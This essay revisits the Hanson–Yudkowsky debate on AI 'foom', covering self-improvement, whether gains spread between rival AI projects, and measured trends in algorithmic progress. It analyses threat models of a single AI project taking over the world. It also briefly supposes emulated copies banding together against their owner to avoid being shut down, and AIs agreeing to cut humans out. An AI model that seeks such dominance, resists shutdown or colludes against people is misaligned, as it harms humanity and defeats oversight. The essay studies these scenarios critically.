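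In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky described the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. This is a better question because the answer can be an amount instead of a yes or no. In ordinary use, however, "recursive self-improvement" is still ambiguous. Der Spiegel (2026) defines it as improvement in a loop, then reports that the AI company Anthropic said such systems did not yet exist but might arrive soon. By the magazine's definition, toolmakers had such systems long ago, so Anthropic must have meant something closer to what Yudkowsky did.

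## Whether innovations would spread between rivals

Even a strong self-improvement loop leads to a takeover only if one project can keep its gains to itself. If rivals copy each improvement within weeks, they all speed up together, producing the fast but shared growth Hanson expected. By 7 December 2008, after almost a month of argument, he thought that "the real sticking point seems to be locality".

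### Past transitions with one winner and with many

Both men accepted that some transitions had a single winner. Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any other, and humans left the other apes far behind. When Hanson brought up Engelbart, Yudkowsky asked what distinguished Engelbart from "the two previous occasions in history where a world takeover successfully occurred", and added that he wasn't thinking of farming or industry, whose gains had spread much more widely.

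In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson suggested that one reason first movers had gained less each time may be that fewer generations now fit into each doubling of the economy. On his figures, one doubling of the hunting economy took about 9,000 generations. If a family line grew 1% faster per generation than its neighbours, that was long enough for it to replace everyone else. One doubling of the farming economy took about 36 generations, in which the same line would gain roughly 40% on its neighbours. The industrial economy doubles in less than one generation.

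Hanson also argued that people had become better at sharing information, so a new idea could now spread without its owners displacing everyone else. Finally, he argued that economies had come to depend on one another. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained much more on outsiders.

Hanson admitted that the argument about generations depends on how long a generation lasts. For machines, it supports the opposite conclusion. If a program can copy itself in an hour and the economy doubles every month, about 700 generations fit into each doubling, far more than the farmers had. He therefore relied mainly on shared information and interdependence.

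He put most weight on how information spreads. In a comment in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he pointed out that once our ancestors had stumbled on the key brain changes, they had almost no way of passing them to chimpanzees, because useful genes rarely cross between species. The changes could spread only as humans spread. Among humans, innovations also spread by imitation and talk, which limits how far the first inventors can get ahead. He asked what barrier would stop innovations from continuing to spread this way.

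Hanson's explanation fits the record, but four cases are too few to rule out a slightly different one. The two transitions with a single winner changed the organisms themselves, while farming and industry changed what people knew and did. Hanson saw a trend towards innovations spreading more easily, which he expected to continue. The same cases fit equally well with a rule that knowledge spreads between rivals and improvements to minds don't. Under that rule, whether a self-improving AI's innovations would spread depends on which of the two it produces.

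### What puts a competitor ahead

In "Friendliness Factors", on 16 November, Hanson treats the problem as ordinary competition. He imagines several firms racing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone and asks how much better the best one will be than the rest. The leader gets further ahead if firms start with unequal resources, if earlier wins help with later ones, if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if the law keeps firms from sharing. Firms stay closer together if information leaks, if they follow common standards, or if they need parts from one another. Extra competitors bring the second-best firm closer to the best but leave the average firm further behind.

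Yudkowsky agreed with all the factors and proposed more. He emphasized recursion, differences in how competitors are built, and advantages that build on themselves, which he thought explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. He also expected AI projects to be more secretive than Engelbart, since they would have different values and might see themselves as racing for the Holy Grail. Hanson didn't see why an AI's successes should build on one another more than those of a human team with good tools.

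### Brain emulation as Hanson's model case

Six days later, in "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson considered whole-brain emulation, the kind of machine intelligence he said he understood best. In his scenario, nobody funds a project with a 1% chance of success while it costs a trillion dollars, even if it would be worth the money to society. Once the cost falls below a billion, dozens of groups try, and most fail within a decade. Eventually one of them produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways of emulating a brain, so he doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead.

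The leader then has to make its emulation cheaper. Hanson expected large gains from cutting corners at first, then many small improvements. The first team to emulate a brain might not be the first to do it cheaply. Once emulated workers cost much less than human ones, some project would start selling them despite the risk of leaks, because the revenue would be hard to resist. Regulators and customers might take months or years to adjust. The winner's shareholders might make trillions, and a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did.

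A year's lead could be very long in the economy Hanson was forecasting. If output doubles every month, a year contains 12 doublings, or about 4,000-fold growth. His conclusion therefore requires leads to shrink as growth speeds up. He had raised this possibility in June, when he considered a first mover's advantage that lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time, but he gave no evidence for it.

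### Shulman's cartel of copies

Guest contributor Carl Shulman thought Hanson had overlooked what a project could do with copies. It could scan a few experts who shared an ideology and copy them to create millions of workers with the same aims, whereas before it could hire from a pool of thousands of experts. The copies could buy up computers and run at high speed to improve the technology further. Shulman expected such a cartel to have "an utterly unprecedented combination of cohesion and scale". A government could go further by scanning only loyal people, testing the loyalty of some copies to destruction, and regularly restoring the others from saved versions to keep their values from drifting.

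Shulman noted that the Manhattan Project found it hard to keep secrets from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism, but had more success keeping them from the Nazis. If secrets escape mainly through people with divided loyalties, a workforce copied from one loyal person might keep them very well, which challenges the claim that innovations leak.

Hanson replied that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He expected a project that wanted profits to choose people for their sanity and earning power, and thought such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He claimed that human projects leak far more to one another than humans ever leaked to chimpanzees, though he didn't deny that projects can keep secrets.

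Twins are a poor comparison because they have lived separate lives, whereas a project could restore its copies every week. A better reason for doubt is that copies that agree with one another are not necessarily loyal to the project that made them. In a later post, Shulman himself imagined millions of copies of a programmer called Alice on one of Google's server farms, just as a new programming language made them all redundant. Google would shut them down when they couldn't pay for their hardware, and the Alices might well stick together against Google.

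Shulman also described how quickly such a workforce would improve its own software:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h\,e(s)$$

Here *s* is the knowledge gained so far, measured in years of research, *h* is the amount of hardware, and *e(s)* is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run, which increases with knowledge. Shulman argued that enough extra hardware would turn slow progress into an explosion. In this equation, though, *h* only changes how quickly a project goes through the same stages. A project with ten times the hardware goes through them ten times as fast, but if its progress would have gradually slowed with less hardware, it still does. The extra speed may be enough to win a race, because the larger project does in one month what takes the smaller one ten months.

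Hanson thought the argument ignored opportunity cost. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $10 an hour to run and other firms will pay $100 an hour to rent one. A project that uses the engineer for its own research gives up the $100 in rent, so its research costs as much as anyone else's. Owning the engineer makes the project rich, but anyone with money can invest in research. Yudkowsky answered that the project would get its workers at wholesale prices while everyone else paid retail. Shulman added that a project might refuse to sell at all, because selling could expose the design and end its monopoly.

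Hanson's accounting is correct for a firm that can sell its product without giving away how to make it. If selling gives the secret away, the market price no longer correctly measures what the project loses by keeping its engineers. So the economic argument can't show that innovations will spread, because the argument itself depends on how easily they spread.

### Improvements that only one mind can use

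Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI's gains to stay with the AI, for much the same reason that our ancestors' gains stayed with them. The AI's gains would mostly be rewrites of its own mind, and people can't install a better algorithm in their cortex or replace their neurons with faster ones.

In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", on 3 December, Yudkowsky argued that other AIs might not be able to use one AI's improvements. Programmers in 2008 could get databases of chess games for a new program, but they couldn't buy ready-made knowledge to add to it. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it in its own internal code. Even two copies of the same program would need a special language to exchange what they had learned since they separated.

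Improvements to code would have the same problem, because a change that helps one program may make no sense in another. Yudkowsky granted that a few general algorithms become widely used. But an AI that could understand such an algorithm and adapt it to its own design would already be able to do AI research, and he expected the takeoff to have begun by that point.

He also criticized Hanson's forecast, though he warned that he might have misunderstood it. As he read it, many specialized AIs would trade skills and speed up together. He thought human abilities depend on so many shared mental parts that an AI able to do biology research could learn many other jobs too, and so would have less need to trade. He compared an AI with just one such ability to a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

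Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) adds that one large mind may be worth more than many small ones. Four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human, even though their brains together are about as large as a human's. A thousand scientists who have together read a whole field must explain what they know to one another in words, while a single mind that had read everything could connect it directly. If Yudkowsky is right, rivals who pooled their knowledge might still not match a project that put all its hardware into one mind. This is plausible, but nobody had built such a mind, so he couldn't say how large the advantage would be.

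A reader of the post questioned whether rewriting code would matter so much. He suspected that a working AI would have a fairly small program that its makers had already optimized well, and that most of the mind would be a vast number of learned connections that even the AI could not understand. This describes today's large neural networks well. It makes self-rewriting look harder but theft look easier, because a thief can copy a file of learned connections without understanding it.

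Yudkowsky also argued that even if AIs shared everything, humans would still be like "a country that no one can invest in", because they couldn't adopt the improvements. In a comment on Hanson's "Wrapping Up", he said it was much easier to argue that AIs would keep up with one another than that humans would keep up with them. He added that AIs that did not value people could simply agree to cut them out. Hanson replied that AIs would need institutions such as property rights to keep peace among themselves, and could not easily exterminate humans without endangering those institutions.

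That is some protection, but many societies have protected property among their own members while taking land from outsiders or keeping slaves. Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether one project could take over. The spread of innovations between AIs would make that hard, but it would not by itself keep people safe.

### Standards and cities

Hanson answered the point about incompatible designs in "Shared AI Wins" on 6 December. He argued that new technologies usually begin in many forms and then settle on a few, and gave steam-powered cars and pneumatic-tube mail as examples of forms that lost. He thought Yudkowsky was judging from visionaries, who like to do things their own way, while companies that sell software try much harder to be compatible. He also thought AI would need an enormous amount of content, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that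 share what they accumulate.

Before he compared a mind to New York at Jane Street, Hanson had made fun of the idea of a perfect city in "Is the City-ularity Near?", a post from February 2010 that the book prints among those from December 2008. According to an analysis he cites, the land in and around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because of how people had organized what was on it. The Earth has about 72,000 other areas of that size. Hanson imagines geniuses who discover a mathematical theory of cities and build a perfect one on cheap land. They earn trillions, design even better cities and finally a war machine, and enslave everybody. Nobody worries about this, he says, because cities, like minds, depend mostly on "getting lots of details right".

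The comparison helps explain why one brilliant theory might not be enough. But it is a strange example for someone who expects innovations to spread, since the details that make New York hard to design also make it hard to copy. Other cities have had centuries to study it, and its land is still worth far more than most of theirs. If minds were like cities in this respect, a leader might keep its advantage for a very long time. But an AI's owner can copy it exactly, and so can anyone who steals it.

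Hanson asked for evidence of a long series of powerful insights into how to design a mind. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply its power by about a million, which he called "nowhere near enough" for a takeover. He had in mind a project that starts out too weak for anyone to notice. In 2008 the world economy was roughly ten million times the size of a project that spent $6 million a year. Today it is only about 2,000 times the size of a company that spends $50 billion a year, a gap that 11 doublings would close. Comparing budgets is a crude measure of power, but a leading company now needs far fewer insights than Hanson's obscure project did. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he said that examples of big, lumpy innovations could change his mind.

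### How far behind the followers are

So far the leading AI developers have not stayed far ahead. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. These figures depend on the choice of tests, and some developers tune their models for well-known tests, so the true lags may be longer. The estimated lags are still mostly within the year that Hanson allowed the first emulation project.

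The leading AI companies are also fairly close together. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 compared models using ratings from a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous chatbots. Within a year, the gap between the top model and the tenth fell from 11.9% of the top rating to 5.4%. With ratings of around 1,400, a 5.4% gap means that people would prefer the top model's answer about three times in five. Some companies had several models in the top ten, but at least half a dozen companies in the United States and China were close to the front. These preferences may also understate differences on hard tasks.

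Methods used to spread most easily through publication. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Companies have since become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size or training method, partly because of competition. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. Secrecy slows rivals down, but they can still hire the researchers. California, where many of the leading companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In mid-2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including several who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models.

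Those reasoning models are a good test of whether secrecy stops rivals from copying a method. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Just over four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched the full version of o1 on several mathematics tests, and published the model and an account of its training. Knowing that the method worked seems to have been a large part of what rivals needed.

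DeepSeek then trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by R1, and the models became much better at mathematics. This goes against Yudkowsky's expectation that differently built AIs would struggle to trade what they had learned. Language models learn from text, which gives them the common language he thought they would lack. He had predicted that cheap computing would lead AIs to share data and redo the learning themselves, which is roughly what happened. He thought this would keep gains local, but it has helped to spread them.

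Companies can learn from a rival's model even when the rival objects. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for training their own. A reader of Hanson's June post had argued that AI would be easier to keep secret than farming or industry, because outsiders could not reverse engineer code that stayed on a server. The code does stay there, but rivals can learn some of what it can do from the answers the company sells.

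Yudkowsky was right about some of what models learn, which can pass only between closely related models. In a 2025 experiment on what they called subliminal learning, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls, but only if both had started from the same or a very similar base model. The most useful skills may still spread more widely.

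### A leader whose AI does its own research

All these channels depend on people or on sales. An AI that made discoveries inside one company would not publish papers or move to a competitor, and the company could stop selling access to it, as Shulman expected a leader to do. In 2025 and 2026, people still directed the research and companies were eager to sell the results, so the lags from those years don't show how long a leader could stay ahead if an AI directed the research and the company stopped selling access.

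They also mostly compare released models. One of the few pieces of evidence about unreleased models favors Hanson. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release a model with that level of ability for several months. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score. Neither company had been able to copy the other's finished model, but they reached this result at almost the same time. Similar people with similar training and hardware often have the same idea at about the same time, and this might remain true of similar AIs.

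A lead of a few months could matter much more if research sped up. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when its AI starts to make research ten times as fast. By the time its nearest rival reaches the same point, the leader has done research that would once have taken nearly six years. If each advance made the next one faster still, the leader would be even further ahead. The rival might catch up by copying those advances much faster than the leader made them, but it would need enough computers as well as the leaked ideas.

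Theft could let a rival catch up more abruptly. A spy who copied the leader's model would get the whole mind at once, including improvements that nobody outside the company understood, whereas chimpanzees had no way to take a human brain and use it. The copied model could then explain its own design, or at least help the rival work it out. Even the rewrites that Yudkowsky considered untradeable would be available to a rival with enough hardware to run them.

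## Machine learning since 2012 as a test of both histories

In 2008 Hanson expected brain emulation to arrive first, and Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI by hand. Neither happened. The most capable AIs are now large neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by billions of connections. They get their knowledge from training, which gradually adjusts the connections to improve the network's answers, rather than from a brain scan or from programmers typing it in.

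Yudkowsky had scorned this route. In a June 2008 post, he wrote that building a neural network and expecting it to think because brains also have neurons was like voodoo. He pointed out that earthworms have neurons too, and that an artificial neuron resembles a real one about as much as a ball bearing resembles a foot. His objection to the reasoning still holds, since the networks of the 1980s resembled brains in the same way and could do very little. But he was wrong to write that nobody would succeed in designing an AI without being able to explain how it would produce intelligence. Engineers built today's models without such an explanation and still don't have a complete one.

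Hanson underrated neural networks for a different reason. In "A.I. Old-Timers", a May 2008 post reprinted in the collection *Our Future*, he wrote that AI mostly needed lots of little innovations, and that people who looked for big ones mostly found the same old ideas, which didn't add much. Neural networks were one of those old ideas, and the usual way of training them had been well known since 1986. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used that method to train a network on 1.2 million labelled photographs, running two graphics cards for about six days. In that year's main image-recognition contest, the right label was missing from their program's five best guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Their network differed from earlier ones mainly in its size and the amount of data.

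### What each history leads one to expect

Hanson's history suggests that many firms will accumulate software over a long period before the growth rate of the world economy jumps, and that the best AI at any time will be only somewhat better than its rivals. Yudkowsky's history suggests that AIs will stay fairly weak until one crosses a threshold and then improves itself far faster than outsiders can follow.

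These forecasts look much the same until the event happens, because both allow for years in which AI improves and the economy hardly changes. The record since 2012 is therefore a better test of what the two men assumed about minds than of the outcomes they predicted.

Hanson set out his assumptions in "I Still Don't Get Foom" (2014), after reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He thought that evolution had filled the brain with well-honed modules, and that a machine with similarly broad abilities would probably need thousands of good ones. As an AI researcher, he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference. He therefore doubted that one small project could improve thousands of modules faster than the rest of the world combined. He compared the idea to that of someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and pictures a blacksmith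 forging it and waving it about in the town square. He also thought that good software ideas mostly had to wait for cheaper hardware, and that software might take centuries to rival human abilities.

The waiting part fits the network of 2012 very well. The modules fit much less well.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using any human games, and became superhuman within three days. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side. Hanson had argued that accumulated knowledge mattered more than architecture, yet AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go. Its design was also simpler than its predecessor's, with one network instead of two.

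Yudkowsky was also struck by the speed. Go programs took about two years to go from never having beaten a professional to playing far better than any human, and they did so without rewriting themselves. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against this, and concluded that something like a foom did not require self-improvement.

Go is an unusually easy subject for a machine to teach itself, because the program knows the rules exactly and can play millions of games to see who wins. Yudkowsky replied that humans had the same rules and still needed centuries. His reply is a good answer about speed, but it doesn't address subjects where nobody can simulate the world perfectly. He also suggested that DeepMind's lead counted against Hanson, who did not expect a single laboratory to get far ahead of everyone else. But the lead was short. In May 2018 Facebook released its own program,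 which was built on DeepMind's published methods and had won all 14 of its games against top professionals.

Hanson had already answered a similar claim about an earlier Go program. On Overcoming Bias he accepted that a small, secretive team can sometimes make a big advance in one product, but thought most gains come in many small lumps. After AlphaGo Zero he added that one narrow system with a simple design is weak evidence of how complicated a broadly capable one must be. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of actual broad systems, of which the brain was arguably the only example so far.

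A programmer can write the basic design of a large language model in a few hundred lines of code, most of which describe a single block that the model repeats many times. The trained model contains hundreds of billions of learned numbers or more, shaped by a large part of everything people have written. Yudkowsky was right that the design could be simple, and Hanson was right that the content would be enormous. But Hanson had expected a newcomer to need a very long time to gather that content, and a model with a simple design could learn it in months.

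This weakens Hanson's best argument against a sudden rise, but it doesn't make one project more likely to rise alone, because much of the training text is available to every company that can afford the computers.

### Later verdicts

In November 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that reality had proved more extreme than his side of the debate. He was unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity a system needed before it began to generalize, and by how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. He also moved away from his 2008 position, concluding that an AI might reach human level or somewhat beyond without any recursive self-improvement, and that the world might then have such AIs for a while before a foom began.

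This is a significant change from 2008, when self-improvement was the centre of Yudkowsky's case and he thought a self-improving machine would either stall or explode. Progress since 2012 came mostly from people building larger systems and training them better, so it neither confirms nor refutes his claim about self-improving machines. It does show that AI can advance a long way by other means.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, partly because companies grow modern AIs through training and don't understand what results. In 2008 Yudkowsky saw this lack of understanding as a reason to expect a network to fail, but he now sees it as a reason to expect one that works and that nobody can control. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Humble Superintelligence*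 (2026), agrees that there is a significant chance of extinction but doesn't think it nearly certain, because he thinks developers could aim for a humble and cautious AI.

Hanson changed his mind much less. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several, and that the current boom looked no different from the outside than earlier ones. In "Foom Update" (May 2022), he called the new systems impressive and accepted that their architecture had substantially affected their performance, though not obviously more than in earlier AI. He saw no reason to think a foom was more likely, because these systems did "basically zero" self-improvement and the best was not much better than the second and third best.

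In "AI Risk, Again" (March 2023), after the release of ChatGPT, Hanson still expected the next economic transition within the next few centuries. He thought it was an odd time to worry, because chatbots were so unlike the self-improving agents people feared. Some readers answered that a program trained to predict the next word could match human performance if it had enough data and hardware. Hanson replied that this wouldn't be enough for a foom, because the program would also have to be good at designing and testing new architectures.

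Hanson's timing now looks badly wrong. Comparing the current boom with earlier ones was a proper outside view, but it led him to dismiss the one that mattered. His remark about self-improvement was fair in 2022 but is now out of date, because AIs write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of the research. His observation that the best systems are close together has held up better, since rivals have usually caught up within months. By autumn 2026 he was writing on Overcoming Bias mostly about cultural drift, his term for changes in a society's values that selection does not correct.

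### Algorithms and computing power

Hanson's history fits if AI improves mainly because companies buy more chips, since the pace then depends on factories, power stations and the wider economy. But if the improvement comes mainly from better software, a machine that writes software could speed up its own progress without waiting for any of these to grow.

Older evidence suggested a rough balance between gains from algorithms and gains from hardware. In 2013 Katja Grace examined several areas of computing, including chess, Go and physics simulations. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) recounts her finding that better algorithms had typically contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. She warned that these estimates were probably optimistic, because people are more likely to notice and measure problems on which progress is fast.

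Software has since come to account for a larger share of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, which means a developer could reach the same ability a year later with about a sixth of the computation. Epoch AI had estimated that the computation used to train leading models grew between fourfold and fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. At those rates, algorithms account for slightly more than half of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

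Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), goes further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Epoch estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$, so most of these Claude models used less than five times as much computation. Three and a half years of sixfold annual improvement would multiply efficiency by about 500.

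But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find out which ideas work. So Hanson may still be right that software ideas can't be used until the hardware is ready, even though the final training run accounts for less of the progress than people assumed.

"Algorithms" in these estimates also covers much besides clever design, including better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published model designs and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. This seems to support Hanson's emphasis on content over Yudkowsky's emphasis on architecture, but it may not hold at larger scales. The largest training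 runs in the study used $10^{19}$ operations, ten million times fewer than $10^{26}$, and some design improvements help much more at large scales.

The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the most important example. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that switching to it from an older kind of network accounted for most of the efficiency gains they could explain between 2012 and 2023, and that its advantage grew with scale. A comparison that starts in 2019 leaves out this switch. Hanson had thought that single architectural insights with huge effects were very rare, and the transformer is probably the best example of one since the debate. Its inventors published it, so it did not give one project control of the field.

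### Signs of acceleration

The research group METR measures AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. In March 2025 it reported that the length of software task a leading model could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching roughly an hour. A year later it estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a very wide margin of error. That is nearly four doublings in a year, where the earlier trend predicted fewer than two. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research had also become harder to measure.

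Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 also suggest acceleration. They show how well 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 could predict text from OpenAI's own codebase after pretraining but before any further training. The measure is log-perplexity, or how improbable a model rated each new piece of text on average, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

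The start of a self-reinforcing loop might look like this, but so might the effect of one very good idea or a better supply of code. The fast period covers less than a year at one company. It makes steady progress a poor assumption, but we can't determine what caused the change from so little evidence.

Whether AI caused it depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. Early estimates relied on asking people. In 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude for about 60% of their work and felt 50% more productive. But in a METR experiment earlier that year, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had actually made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, though people may be no better at judging their own speed.

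Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research AI performs. This is more informative than a survey, but AI's share of the work does not measure how much faster the research goes. If AI does 90% of a project instantly and people do the other 10% at their old pace, the project goes ten times as fast. If that remaining 10% consists of experiments that take weeks on scarce computers, smarter AI may hardly speed it up further.

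Outsiders have had little chance to check how much AI is speeding up AI research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Even researchers at the two organisations, who had seen that evidence, were very unsure how to interpret it.

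### How strong the software loop is

If AI did all the research on a fixed number of computers, doubling the software's efficiency would let the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. As in Good's loop, progress would then speed up only if the next doubling were less than twice as hard to find.

Researchers describe this with a number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort makes software four times as efficient. If *r* is one half, it takes four times the effort to double efficiency once. Each doubling of efficiency then needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before, and twice as many researchers are available to do it. If $T_n$ is the time that the *n*th doubling takes,

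$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

The ratio equals one when *r* is one, so *r* = 1 is the threshold for progress that keeps accelerating by itself, as *k* = 1 was for Yudkowsky.

If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, each later doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the one before it and takes 0.89 times as long. The second takes 5.3 months, the third 4.8 and the tenth about two. Software becomes a thousand times as efficient in a little over three years, compared with five years at a constant pace.

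With an *r* of 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research as the last and takes 1.19 times as long, so progress continues but slows. The second doubling takes just over seven months and the tenth more than two years. The same thousandfold gain takes about 12 years.

Crossing the threshold therefore wouldn't be enough to produce a foom. An *r* of 1.2 would be extraordinary by historical standards, but it wouldn't take a machine from weak to dominant in a weekend. That would require a much higher *r* or much faster first doublings, perhaps because AI researchers already far outnumbered human ones or worked much faster.

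Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of one. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above one for some other kinds of software, with a lot of uncertainty. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden chose 1.2 as their central estimate for AI, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the one before, and at the top it takes three-fifths as long. They thought it about 60% likely that automated research would fit more than three years of normal progress into one year, and about 20% likely that it would fit in more than ten. The range includes both a quick stall and an explosion, so it can't settle the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky, but it is much more useful than their exchange about whether tools were "recursive".

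The formula also leaves out experiments. If extra researchers must share the same computers, doubling their number may produce much less than double the research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this effect in 2025 with data from four AI companies. In one version of their model, researchers could easily make up for a shortage of computing power, but in another, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, they could hardly do so.

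A related problem is that some algorithms may help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Some past software progress may therefore be due to companies using more computers, and that progress would not happen on a fixed number of them. Davidson accepts that this makes an explosion less likely, but he thinks the effect is small if companies compare algorithms every few months, as he guesses they do, because the scale of training changes little in that time. He asks the companies to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

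In 2014 Hanson asked why one project should improve so much faster than all the others. Even a high *r* would not explain this, because several companies with similar AIs and similar numbers of computers would all have much the same loop. A high *r* would, however, make any early lead more valuable.

Informed people still disagree about the odds of an intelligence explosion, though less than Hanson and Yudkowsky did. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance of one before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. In 2022, Erdil had used Hanson's growth modes to get a 14% chance of an economic transition within 40 years. The two events are not identical, but he now gives a higher probability to something at least as dramatic happening within about two years, and the record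 of economic growth has hardly changed since 2022.

### The effect on output so far

None of this has yet changed economic growth very much. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much building data centres had raised American output by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on them had risen to 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but this raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment was imported. With the accompanying stock market boom included, the effect was about 0.6%.

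These figures measure the effect of spending on AI, and a hotel-building boom could have a similar effect. For Hanson's history, the important question is whether AI makes the economy more productive. Furman thinks it has begun to, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also find small effects, and think the causes of the recent rise in productivity growth probably predate generative AI. Most firms were using AI only lightly or not at all.

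One explanation is that AIs still lack some ordinary abilities that jobs require. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he says he has long argued that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn. If he is right, output could rise quickly once developers fix the problem.

On his blog, Conversable Economist (2026), the economist Timothy Taylor gives a reason to expect a slower rise. He draws on Kremer's O-ring theory, in which the weakest part of a process limits the whole. If software made up 2% of a country's spending and became free, people could buy about 2% more of everything else. Growth would then depend on whatever had not improved. Hanson had made much the same argument, but thought machines able to replace human workers might be an exception. Today's AIs can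 do many kinds of office work but far fewer physical jobs, so the exception doesn't yet apply to them.

Small effects on output in 2026 are not much evidence against Hanson's forecast, since he expected a new growth mode to look at first like an ordinary good year. They are also no evidence against Yudkowsky's, since he has long doubted that AI would greatly raise output before it became dangerous.

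## What the two men said an outside view requires

Events since 2008 have not shown whose precedents were right, so it matters how Hanson and Yudkowsky chose them. They disagreed about when past cases can support a forecast, and had first argued about this three years before the debate.

### The exchange of 2005

On 11 October 2005, Hanson posted part of a book review to extropy-chat, a mailing list for futurists. The review quoted Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo, who thought the outside view was obviously much more likely to be realistic than the inside view when people apply both with equal skill. Hanson asked whether futurists overestimated technical change because they imagined how a particular invention would come about instead of checking how long similar inventions had taken.

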